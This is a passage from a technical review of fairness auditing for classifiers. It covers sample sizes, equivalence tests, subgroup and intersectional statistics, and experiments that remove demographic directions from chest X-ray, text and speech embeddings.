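With the effusion figures (TPRs of 0.84 and 0.79, base rates of 27% and 17%) and no tolerance, the auditor needs about 9,000 patients, 58% of them Black. If only 20% of the sample were Black, the auditor would need about 17,300. With a tolerance of 0.02, even the best split between the groups requires 25,000. Testing demographic parity requires fewer people because every person counts. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to test the TPR gap as to test the difference in flagged shares.

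For an existing data set, the same arithmetic gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 standard errors, or 14 percentage points with 80 and 400 positives. Kim and colleagues report a minimum detectable effect of 0.0019 for their test of subgroup AUROC gaps after removal. The test is very sensitive, but it pools 120 combinations of model, finding and patient characteristic, so it could have missed a larger change in a single combination.

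Without this figure, a list of significant gaps can mislead. Roy and colleagues simulated 16 disease-prediction tasks and audited each for 15 patient characteristics. The number of tasks in which a characteristic showed a significant gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 with the gap divided by its minimum detectable effect. The data were synthetic, but any audit tends to flag the characteristics for which it has enough people to detect a gap.

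### Why a non-significant gap is not a closed gap

Many audits test whether a gap differs from zero and treat a non-significant result as favorable. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a procedure that issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the test fails to reject equal performance. Suppose a system catches 70% of ill patients in the smaller group and 80% in the larger. With 80 ill patients in the smaller group and 400 in the larger, a test of this kind would miss that gap and certify the system about 56% of the time, and more often with less data.

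*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses equivalence testing instead, which drug regulators adopted to establish that two products work alike. The auditor sets a tolerance before looking at the data, and the system passes only if the data rule out a gap larger than that. For a 5% test, the 90% confidence interval for the gap has to lie entirely within the tolerance. Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. The table applies this idea to TPRs of about 0.8, with a tolerance of 0.05 in either direction. There, a system fails if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance.

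| Positives in each group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Differs significantly from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 400 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No | Insufficient information |
| 1,370 and 1,370 | 0.02 | −0.005 to 0.045 | No | Pass |
| 1,370 and 1,370 | 0.04 | 0.015 to 0.065 | Yes | Insufficient information |
| 1,370 and 1,370 | 0.09 | 0.065 to 0.115 | Yes | Fail |

A standard test gives the same result for the top two rows, although only one is evidence of a small gap. With 80 and 400 positives, the interval is wider than the tolerance range, so no measured gap could pass. An auditor can calculate this before collecting any outcomes.

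The choice of test also determines who has the burden of proof. Singh and colleagues suggest that outside auditors assume the gap is tolerable, so that a significant result shows unfairness, while developers trying to show that their own model is fair should assume it is intolerable. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) advise auditors to limit false alarms before a formal accusation by requiring the lower confidence bound of the gap to exceed the tolerance. For early screening, they offer more sensitive tests that miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms near the tolerance. These screening tests suit an engineer who is still deciding whether to investigate a removal.

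### The largest gap among several groups

With more than two groups, audits often report the difference between the best and the worst group. This max–min gap is too large on average because the auditor picks the extremes after seeing the results. Suppose four groups have the same true TPR and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, which corresponds to 100 positives per group at a TPR of 0.8. The expected max–min gap is then 0.08, and about one audit in twenty will show a gap of 0.15 or more. If the auditor splits the same people into 16 groups that also have equal true TPRs, each standard error doubles and the expected gap rises to about 0.28.

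*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six summaries of performance differences between groups, including max–min differences and ratios, and found that all of them exaggerate those differences. An auditor who compares the max–min gap by age with the max–min gap by language may therefore be ranking the two attributes by how many categories they have and how large those categories are. The same problem can arise when a removal is fitted on two race groups and evaluated on five.

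The variance between groups is easier to correct. On average, the variance of the measured rates equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so the auditor can subtract that average from the measured variance. For example, four groups with measured TPRs of 0.75, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.85 have a standard deviation of 0.042. If each TPR has a standard error of 0.04, the corrected standard deviation is 0.012.

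An ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because resampling adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the data. In a simulation by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally well-served groups, 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never included the true value of zero, even after the simple correction. When they subtracted both layers of noise, the intervals included zero 99.7% of the time. For an income classifier tested on the Adult census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear TPR differences by race and by age, while the corrected ones included zero. This doesn't establish that the TPRs are equal, because some of the groups were too small to tell.

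### Combinations of attributes

Gaps can also hide in combinations of attributes. In this example, each of the four combinations has 100 patients with the disease:

| TPR | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Women | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The head misses 30% of ill Black men and ill White women, compared with 10% of ill Black women and ill White men. An audit by sex alone or by race alone finds no gap.

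Removing the sex and race directions can also leave differences between combinations of sex and race. Suppose one number in the embedding averages +1 for White men and Black women and −1 for White women and Black men, with equally many people in each combination. Men and women then have the same average, and so do Black and White patients, so removing the two directions doesn't change the number. To equalise all four averages, the engineer has to fit the removal to an attribute with four categories, one for each combination, which deletes up to three directions instead of two.

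Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, measured how much is lost by considering attributes one at a time. They predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed, using 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. They tested two methods, neither of which removes directions from an embedding. The first adjusts the scores until they match observed frequencies within every group and score range. The second trains the model to balance overall accuracy against the highest false-negative rate (FNR) of any group. Doing worse for a group the model already serves well doesn't help it meet this goal, so levelling down is less likely than if the goal were equal rates.

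They ran each method with race or ethnicity and gender as separate attributes (marginal debiasing) and with their combinations (intersectional debiasing). The table shows averages across the combined groups.

| | No debiasing | Marginal | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Beth Israel | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False-negative rate, Beth Israel | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |

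Overall AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original. At Boston Children's, the intersectional method lowered the average FNR from 0.108 to 0.102, while the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many flagged patients are true positives, fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The averages improved consistently across two quite different hospitals, which supports measuring combinations, although separate debiasing achieved roughly half or more of the improvement in each row of the table.

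The results for the smallest groups are much weaker evidence. The Boston Children's data contain 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native children, 11 of which ended in admission. Lett and colleagues report that the FNR for the non-Hispanic boys among these children fell from 0.134 to 0.103 (P = 0.02). Both rates are based on at most 11 admissions, and their intervals run from zero to about 0.3. The test compared 100 random splits of the same visits, so the P value indicates that the difference recurs across splits, but not that it would recur among new children.

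### Searching many subgroups

The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Five race categories, two sexes and four age bands give 40 groups. If the auditor tests each group at the 5% level and no group truly differs, on average two will appear significant, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87% if the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a gap for any of the 40 groups is significant only if its P value is below 0.00125. *FairTree* (2026), a method that searches for subgroups with different performance, combines permutation tests with this correction. The correction also lowers sensitivity. With 80 and 400 positives, it raises the minimum detectable effect from 14 to 20 percentage points, so finding no gap after the correction is even weaker evidence of equal performance.

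The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It orders the P values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and flags the corresponding group and all those before it. On average, at most 5% of the flagged groups are false alarms. Tang and colleagues prove this for large samples and groups that do not overlap. For overlapping groups, such as Black women and women over 70, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses a bootstrap to calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once. The method weights groups by size so the noise in tiny groups does not widen the bounds for large ones.

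An auditor with enough data can also split it in half, find the worst-served groups in one half, and measure only those groups in the other. This avoids the exaggeration that comes from choosing the worst groups and measuring them on the same data.

### Small groups and missing labels

Some groups are too small for the standard formula. If the head correctly identifies all 8 positives in a group, the estimated TPR is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) switches to a Bayesian interval when any of the counts being compared is below 30. With a uniform prior on the TPR, the 95% Bayesian interval for this group runs from 0.66 to nearly 1.

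Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any disadvantage in its share of favourable decisions to be statistically significant. If a classifier rejects 90% of the population, a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. For smaller groups, an audit can only report that there is too little data to tell whether the group is disadvantaged.

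Pooling gives more stable estimates by moving each group's rate towards the overall rate, with the largest moves for the smallest groups. Suppose the overall TPR is 0.80, true TPRs vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the head correctly classifies 12 of 20 positives in one group. The group's raw TPR is 0.60, but its pooled estimate is 0.75. Pooled estimates are likely to be closer to the true rates on average, but if the head does fail this group, pooling hides most of the failure. The auditor should therefore report the raw count next to the pooled estimate.

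Dropping small groups or merging them under "other" hides how well the model performs on them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends measures, based on hypothesis tests, that give developers an incentive to collect more data about such groups. A measure that lets a group pass because it has few members gives developers an incentive to collect less.

An auditor should report people with missing attribute labels as a separate group, since they may differ from the rest in ways that affect the model. At Boston Children's, 38% of visits had the race category "other", which included patients who declined to answer and those whose race was unknown.

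Some auditors guess the missing labels, for example from surnames and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) reports that one common method of this kind identifies most groups with an AUROC above 0.9, but reaches only 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest. Wrong labels often make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true TPRs are 0.90 and 0.70, 5% of the positives labelled as group 0 belong to group 1, and 20% of those labelled as group 1 belong to group 0. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the head's errors, the measured TPRs are 0.89 and 0.74, so the measured gap is 0.15 instead of 0.20. If the two kinds of error are related, the measured gap can also be too large.

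### Comparing similar patients

Even a precisely measured gap needs interpretation. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) considered six ways groups can differ, such as different disease rates or different symptoms of the same disease. In all six, even the best possible predictions can perform unequally across groups on some measures. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect an unequal world.

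They recommend a weighted comparison alongside the usual one. Suppose a head catches 95% of large effusions and 65% of small ones in both groups. If 60% of the effusions in group 0 are large, compared with 30% in group 1, the TPRs are 0.83 and 0.74. Weighting group 0's patients to match group 1's mix of sizes lowers its TPR to 0.74, so the difference in size accounts for the entire gap. (Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the weighted whole population, but the principle is the same.)

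The weighted comparison does not rule out the head as a cause of the gap. A better head might catch more small effusions, which would help group 1 most, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from a real difference between groups. The result also depends on which variables the auditor matches. If doctors overlook small effusions in one group, those patients are never counted as positives, and both the raw and the weighted comparison can be wrong. The auditor then needs explicit assumptions about who is missing from the data.

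### What bias-audit rules require

Legal rules require much less than this protocol. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. DCWP, the city's consumer and worker protection agency, requires an independent audit within the year before use. The audit must include selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by their combinations, though auditors may leave categories with less than 2% of the data out of the ratios. An impact ratio is a category's rate divided by the highest category's rate, as Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* explains. It does not use outcomes, so it does not measure differences in TPR or FPR. The useful mortgage classifier in the earlier example had equal error rates in both groups but selected 40% of one and 26% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.65.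 Employers do not have to act on the audit's results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that a state audit in December 2025 found significant gaps in enforcement. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it sets no performance measure or permitted gap. Its rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, will apply only from 2 December 2027, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* sets out. An amendment described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also widens the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct bias, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. Such use must be strictly necessary.

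## What removal did to subgroup gaps in experiments

In one large chest X-ray study, removing race left the race gap in AUROC almost unchanged. In another, removing sex, race and age together cut an age gap in missed diagnoses by two thirds. Results for text and speech vary just as much. The effect of removal seems to depend mainly on how strongly the attribute predicts the outcome, which measure the researchers chose and whether they retrained the head, but few studies vary these one at a time.

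### Chest X-rays: a race gap that stayed

Kim and colleagues used 230,697 MIMIC-CXR radiographs of 60,518 patients. They trained linear heads to predict ten labels, such as pleural effusion and pneumonia, from the embeddings of nine image models. Three of the models had been trained on overlapping data, so the main removal tests used the other six.

To remove an attribute, they fitted a regression that predicts the embedding from the attribute, subtracted the prediction from each embedding and retrained the head. They did this for 24 attributes, including 20 medical conditions. Five of them show how far encoding and linear use can diverge:

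| Attribute | Encoding (linear probe) | Linear use (fall in the head's AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race, Black or White | AUROC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Age | 56% of variance explained | 0.012 |
| Atrial fibrillation | AUROC 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.018 |

Linear use tended to rise with the odds ratio, which measures how strongly an attribute and a finding occur together. The odds ratio accounted for about half of the variation across 1,440 combinations of model, attribute and finding. Information about a patient's sex adds little to a head's predictions because men and women have these findings at similar rates, but age adds more because enlarged hearts and effusions become more common as people get older.

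Kim and colleagues measured the race gap as the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among White, Black, Asian and other patients, and averaged it over models and findings.

| Attributes removed | Race gap in AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.071 |
| Race | 0.070 |
| Heart failure and atrial fibrillation | 0.079 |
| Race, heart failure and atrial fibrillation | 0.079 |

Removing the heart conditions widened the gap. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the heads losing information needed for the diagnosis, and losing more of it for some groups than for others.

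A further test removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, and measured the gaps by sex and by age. Overall AUROC fell by 0.026, but the gaps widened by only 0.0003 on average. They narrowed in 58 of the 120 combinations, close to the half expected by chance. The gap for pleural effusion fell from 0.018 to 0.006, while the gap for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 0.031 to 0.038.

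### Why the race gap did not move

Kim and colleagues attribute the race gap to differences between groups in how findings appear and how common they are. Base rates differed by up to 20 percentage points between race groups. A race direction does not contain these differences, so removing it leaves them in place.

Chance probably explains part of the gap too. Averaged over all findings, the four groups' AUROCs were nearly equal, between 0.752 and 0.767. The average gap between the best and worst groups is much larger because those groups change from one finding to the next. Kim and colleagues included any group with at least 30 images, so noise inflates the gap, and no removal method can reduce that part of it.

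The removal method also made a change in each race group's AUROC unlikely. The regression predicts the same embedding for everyone in a race group, so subtracting its prediction shifts all of the group's embeddings by the same amount. A linear head with unchanged weights would then rank the group's members exactly as before, leaving the AUROC the same. Only new weights can change it, and retraining was unlikely to change the weights much because the heads had barely used race. Removing heart failure, by contrast, shifts embeddings within a race group by different amounts.

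The comparison between models also provides no evidence that heads that make more linear use of race have larger race gaps. DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, tied for the highest linear use of race (0.0018) and had the smallest race gap (0.056). A model trained on chest X-rays had the lowest linear use (0.0011) and one of the largest gaps (0.083).

After the removal, multilayer probes still predicted sex and race, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. A nonlinear or fine-tuned head might still use this information, so Kim and colleagues limit their conclusion to linear use.

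The data come from one hospital, and many of the patients were in intensive care or the emergency department. A computer program made some errors when extracting the labels from radiologists' reports. In a second dataset, from Stanford, there was again a race gap, and removing race again barely reduced the heads' performance.

Kim and colleagues also apply the minimum detectable effect of about 0.002 from their sex and age test to the race gap. The race gap is about twice as large and involves smaller groups, so its uncertainty may be greater.

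### Chest X-rays: an age gap that shrank

Askari and Golnari sampled 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public collection of radiographs from Stanford. They used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together, then trained multilayer heads with 512 hidden units. They used separate validation data to choose a single threshold for each label, which applied to all patients.

They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of radiographs with an abnormality that the head labels "No Finding". They compared each age group with patients aged 60 to 80, the largest age group, and compared Black patients with White patients. A positive gap means the head misses disease more often in a group than in its comparison group.

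| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| 80 and over | −0.027 | 0.035 | not stated | not stated |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

For patients under 40, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.073 to 0.153 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.027 to 0.042 on RAD-DINO. The reduction in the Black–White gap on BiomedCLIP may be due to chance, because its interval includes zero. Overall AUROC fell by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO.

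The offset identity may explain the age results. The outcome here is "No Finding", which is probably most common among young adults, so a head that uses age will raise young patients' scores for this label, even when they are ill. Removing age takes away some of that increase. Patients over 80 are probably the least likely to have normal radiographs, so removing age should raise their scores. On BiomedCLIP, their underdiagnosis rate went from 2.7 points below the comparison group's to 3.5 points above it.

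If a linear head separated ill from healthy patients equally well at every age, removal would reverse the gap, giving patients under 40 the lower underdiagnosis rate. With the multilayer heads, the gap shrank but did not reverse, perhaps because these heads could still recover some information about age. After removal, a multilayer probe predicted age group with an AUROC of 0.561 on BiomedCLIP and 0.692 on RAD-DINO. The gap also shrank less on RAD-DINO, but with only two models, this could be a coincidence.

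The size of the effect is uncertain. The intervals come from three runs that each split the same 15,000 patients into new training and test sets. The test sets overlap, so the variation between runs does not fully reflect how the results might differ for new patients. Askari and Golnari also fitted LEACE on all the patients, including those in the test sets, which a hospital could not do for future patients.

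The experiment removed three attributes at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing the age direction. The paper reports only the gaps, not each group's underdiagnosis rate, so the gap may have narrowed because the heads missed more disease in patients aged 60 to 80.

The researchers did not test removal on their second data set, NIH ChestX-ray14, where the baseline gaps looked different from those in CheXpert. They also did not pool the fairness results from the two data sets.

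### What could explain the contrast

The choice of measure could explain much of the difference between the two studies. As in the earlier example with different base rates, moving all of a group's scores up or down changes its error rates at a common threshold but not its AUROC. Kim and colleagues' before-and-after comparison could not detect such a shift, while Askari and Golnari's could. Before removal, Kim and colleagues found FPR gaps by age and race of 0.14 to 0.17 at a threshold, compared with AUROC gaps of 0.05 to 0.07.

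The attribute probably also matters. In Kim and colleagues' data, linear use was eight times higher for age than for race, so removing age can change more. Askari and Golnari found clear changes by age and uncertain or small ones by race. But the attribute cannot be the whole explanation. When Kim and colleagues removed age along with the two heart conditions, the average AUROC gap by sex and age did not shrink.

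The type of head is a less likely explanation. A multilayer head can recover part of what a linear removal hides from a linear head, so Askari and Golnari's experiment should have shown smaller changes, not larger ones. The two experiments also differ in their hospitals, image models and removal methods. LEACE removes a direction from the head's input, whereas Kim and colleagues' subtraction only moves the groups relative to each other.

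Neither study isolates the effect of any of these differences. A useful experiment would measure AUROC and underdiagnosis for the same heads before and after the same removal. If only the underdiagnosis gap changed, the contrast between the two studies would be due more to the measure than to the hospital or the patients.

### Occupation biographies

The standard text experiment uses short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The head predicts the profession. Researchers calculate the difference between men's and women's TPRs for each profession, then square the differences, average them across professions and take the square root. Squaring prevents a gap that favours women in one profession from cancelling a gap that favours men in another.

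In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to three representations of 393,423 biographies. The simplest was a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs. The second was the sum of a biography's FastText word embeddings, and the third was an embedding from BERT.

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
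| FastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

Ravfogel and colleagues obtained these large reductions by training the gender probe in each round of INLP on people from one randomly chosen profession, rather than on the whole population. This version of INLP therefore targets the dependence between gender and the representation among people in the same profession, which is what a TPR gap reflects.

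For BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues needed 300 rounds of removal. In each round, they trained a probe and removed the direction it used. Accuracy fell by almost six percentage points, so general damage to the embeddings may account for part of the reduction in the gap.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment in 2023 with a removal over the whole population, which deletes a single direction.

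| Condition | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with a refitted head | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The paper's description is brief, but the middle row appears to come from a head that was not refitted to the altered embeddings. Refitting undid about two thirds of the improvement. The new head could rely more on other features that help identify a profession and also differ between men and women in that profession. An engineer who retrains the head should therefore expect a result closer to 0.158 than to 0.084.

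Before removal, professions with a higher share of women tended to have TPR gaps more favourable to women, with a correlation of 0.867. After LEACE, the correlation was 0.392. This suggests that the original head used gender to help predict profession, and that removal reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on the same biographies with a different task and measure. Their heads predicted whether a person was a professor. They varied how strongly being a professor was associated with being male in the training data, and made the two unrelated in the test set. They retrained the heads with a penalty on large weights. SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL by more as the association in the training data grew stronger, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of profession and gender where it was lowest.

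The main SPLINCE results do not include a TPR gap, so they do not show whether SPLINCE narrows it. Accuracy for the worst-served group can rise while the gap stays the same, if every group improves. SPLINCE's advantage also depends on the penalty, since without it the three methods are equivalent for a retrained linear head.

### Varying the link between attribute and outcome

A tweet-classification experiment in Ravfogel and colleagues' INLP paper shows more directly when removal has an effect. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the attribute was the author's dialect, either African-American English or Standard American English. The data always contained equal numbers of each dialect and each sentiment. Ravfogel and colleagues varied only the share of happy tweets and the share of sad tweets that were in African-American English, and the two shares always added up to 100%.

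| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Removal barely changed the gap at 50%, where dialect gives no information about sentiment, so the remaining gap of 0.16 cannot come from different base rates. One possible cause is that the underlying model, which was trained on millions of tweets to predict emojis, represents sentiment less clearly in one of the dialects.

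At 80%, a head that used only dialect would be right four times out of five. Removal took away this shortcut and reduced the gap by two thirds, but accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Some of the lost accuracy came from the shortcut, which would fail on tweets in which dialect and sentiment were unrelated. But the gap may have shrunk partly because the head made more mistakes in both groups.

The same pattern appeared in the X-ray data, where linear use followed the odds ratio between attribute and finding. These results are stronger evidence than the X-ray data because the researchers set the association themselves and kept the task and encoder the same.

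### Stack Exchange answers

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, tested removal on four forums of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used heads to predict from embeddings of the question and answer whether users would rate the answer as helpful. They averaged the results over BERT and two larger language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and kept each author's posts in a single part of the data.

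Shao and colleagues used SAL, which deletes the directions that vary most with the attribute, and then trained a new head. For an attribute with two groups, SAL is the same as mean projection. The table gives the TPR gap in percentage points before and after removal. With more than two groups, the gap is twice the standard deviation of the groups' TPRs.

| Attribute of the author | StackOverflow | Mathematics | SuperUser | English |
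|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 8.6 → 0.2 | 11.8 → 1.8 | 8.8 → 3.9 | 9.8 → 4.9 |
| Engagement | 7.7 → 0.5 | 8.5 → 2.1 | 8.4 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 3.6 |
| Country | 11.5 → 3.4 | 9.7 → 7.1 | 7.0 → 3.0 | 10.1 → 9.8 |
| Display name | 4.9 → 2.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 4.1 → 4.4 | 9.9 → 9.1 |
| Gender | 0.3 → 0.8 | 2.8 → 2.8 | 11.6 → 11.6 | 9.9 → 9.8 |

Shao and colleagues also deleted 50 random directions as a control. This raised or lowered the gaps by up to 2.0 points, so smaller changes in the table are weak evidence of an effect. Twelve of the 20 gaps fell by more than 2.0 points, including all eight for reputation and engagement and three of the four for country. None of the gender gaps fell by that much. Accuracy dropped by at most 1.3 percentage points.

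Removal thus worked most reliably for two attributes that are not protected. Reputation on these sites and the rating of an answer both come largely from other users' votes, so signs of an experienced author should help a head predict the rating. Country and gender may help it less.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gender results to the small size of the original gaps. That could explain the result on StackOverflow, where the gap was 0.3 points, but not on SuperUser, where the gap was 11.6 points, one of the largest in the study, and did not change. Errors in the gender labels are a more likely explanation. The study inferred gender by matching display names against lists of baby names from England and Wales, and wrong labels make the estimates of both the gender direction and the gap less accurate. The heads in the gender tests also performed poorly, with accuracy between 54% and 59% on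 a task where guessing gives 50%.

The paper's main proposal is a variant that needs no attribute labels. It deletes the 50 directions that vary most with the text of forum users' profiles. On the English forum, this reduced the display-name gap to 6.2 points, compared with 9.1 for SAL. On the Mathematics forum, it reduced the country gap to 4.2 points, compared with 7.1, but accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, a loss of about a third of the head's advantage over guessing. The variant also deletes more directions than SAL, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from using the profile text.

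### Speech recognition

Removal might work less well for speech because accent and content share the same sound signal. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, that removing a sensitive characteristic from speech often harms performance. They cite an experiment in which partially removing accent raised both the overall error rate and the gap between accents.

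In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) tested Wav2Vec2-base, a speech recognition model, on 100 recordings in each of seven English accents. Parekh measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Eight directions in an early layer together predicted accent with 96.3% accuracy. Parekh halved each embedding's component along these directions and left the rest of the model unchanged.

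| Accent | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| US | 19.4% | 19.3% |
| African | 27.1% | 27.5% |
| Bermuda | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Singapore | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| Wales | 39.4% | 40.1% |
| Malaysia | 39.8% | 40.4% |
| Indian | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| Highest minus lowest | 21.3 points | 21.7 points |

Parekh concludes that the directions for accent overlap with those the model needs to tell speech sounds apart, and that weakening them most harms recognition of accents the model already handles poorly. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that the gap widened is weak. If the recordings average ten words, the increase for Indian speakers is about three extra errors per 1,000 words. Parekh gives no confidence interval for the change and does not compare it with the effect of weakening random directions.

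The experiment also only halved the components, which leaves half the original difference between the groups' averages along each direction. A linear probe can make up for this by doubling its weights, so the embedding contains as much linear information about accent as before. The directions were also uncertain, because estimates from two random halves of the data differed by up to about 50 degrees. The experiment shows that weakening accent directions in a frozen model did not help, but it did not test complete removal.

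Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, removed gender completely from two larger speech models by applying LEACE at every layer, but they reported only overall word error rates, not the gap between genders. For Wav2Vec2, the overall rate hardly changed, from 2.76% to 2.77% on recordings of audiobooks. For HuBERT, it rose from 2.07% to 2.90%, a relative increase of 40%.

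Krishnan and colleagues did not report separate error rates for men and women, so their results cannot show whether removing the gender signal narrowed a gap between them. They found that the early layers restored almost all of the linear gender signal after each removal, and only the last two layers did not. If an engineer removes the signal only once, near the start of such a model, the next layer will probably restore most of it.

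### The measured gaps in one table

Gaps in the table are decimals unless labeled as percentage points. The table leaves out the chest-tube experiment (where removal reversed a gap), the student-model study (which measured predicted gaps), and tests of nonlinear or adversarial removal.

| Study | Attribute and data | Head | Measure | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Linear, retrained | AUROC | 0.071 | 0.070 |
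| Askari and Golnari | Age under 40, BiomedCLIP | Multilayer, retrained | Underdiagnosis | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| Askari and Golnari | Age under 40, RAD-DINO | Multilayer, retrained | Underdiagnosis | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Gender, biographies (BERT) | Linear, retrained | TPR | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Dialect, tweets, no link to outcome | Linear, retrained | TPR | 0.19 | 0.16 |
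| Ravfogel and colleagues | Dialect, tweets, strong link to outcome | Linear, retrained | TPR | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| *LEACE* | Gender, biographies (BERT) | Linear, apparently not refitted | TPR | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| *LEACE* | Gender, biographies (BERT) | Linear, refitted | TPR | 0.198 | 0.158 |
| Holstege and colleagues | Gender, biographies (professors) | Linear, retrained with a penalty | Worst-group accuracy | not reported | not reported |
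| Shao and colleagues | Reputation, StackOverflow | Small classifier, retrained | TPR | 8.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Shao and colleagues | Country, English forum | Small classifier, retrained | TPR | 10.1 points | 9.8 points |
| Parekh | Accent, half removed | Rest of the model frozen | Word error rate | 21.3 points | 21.7 points |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Gender, two speech models | Linear, frozen | Overall word error rate | not reported | not reported |

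The numbers are not comparable from row to row, because the measures and the number of groups differ.

Shao and colleagues were also the only ones to compare the change in the gap with the effect of deleting random directions. The lack of this control matters most for INLP, because it removed 300 directions from BERT.

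## Finding the cause of a gap that remains

Suppose a hospital has removed the attribute direction from its chest X-ray embeddings and retrained a linear head to detect pleural effusion. With the same threshold for both groups, the head detects 84% of the effusions in group 0 and 72% of those in group 1. The test set has 4,000 patients with effusions in group 0 and 2,000 in group 1, so the 95% interval around this 12-point gap is about ±2.3 points, and chance cannot explain the gap. The figures in this invented example come from a calculation that assumes bell-shaped score distributions.

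An auditor can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time and measuring the gap again:

| Test | TPR, group 0 | TPR, group 1 | Remaining gap | Accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.84 | 0.72 | 12 points | |
| Give group 1 a threshold that equalises the FPRs | 0.84 | 0.76 | 8 points | 4 points |
| Weight group 0 to group 1's mix of large and small effusions | 0.79 | 0.76 | 3 points | 5 points |
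| Project group 1's learning curve to group 0's number of training patients | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1 point | 2 points |
| Correct a sample of the labels | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1 point | None detected |
| Let the head's weights differ by group | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1 point | None detected |

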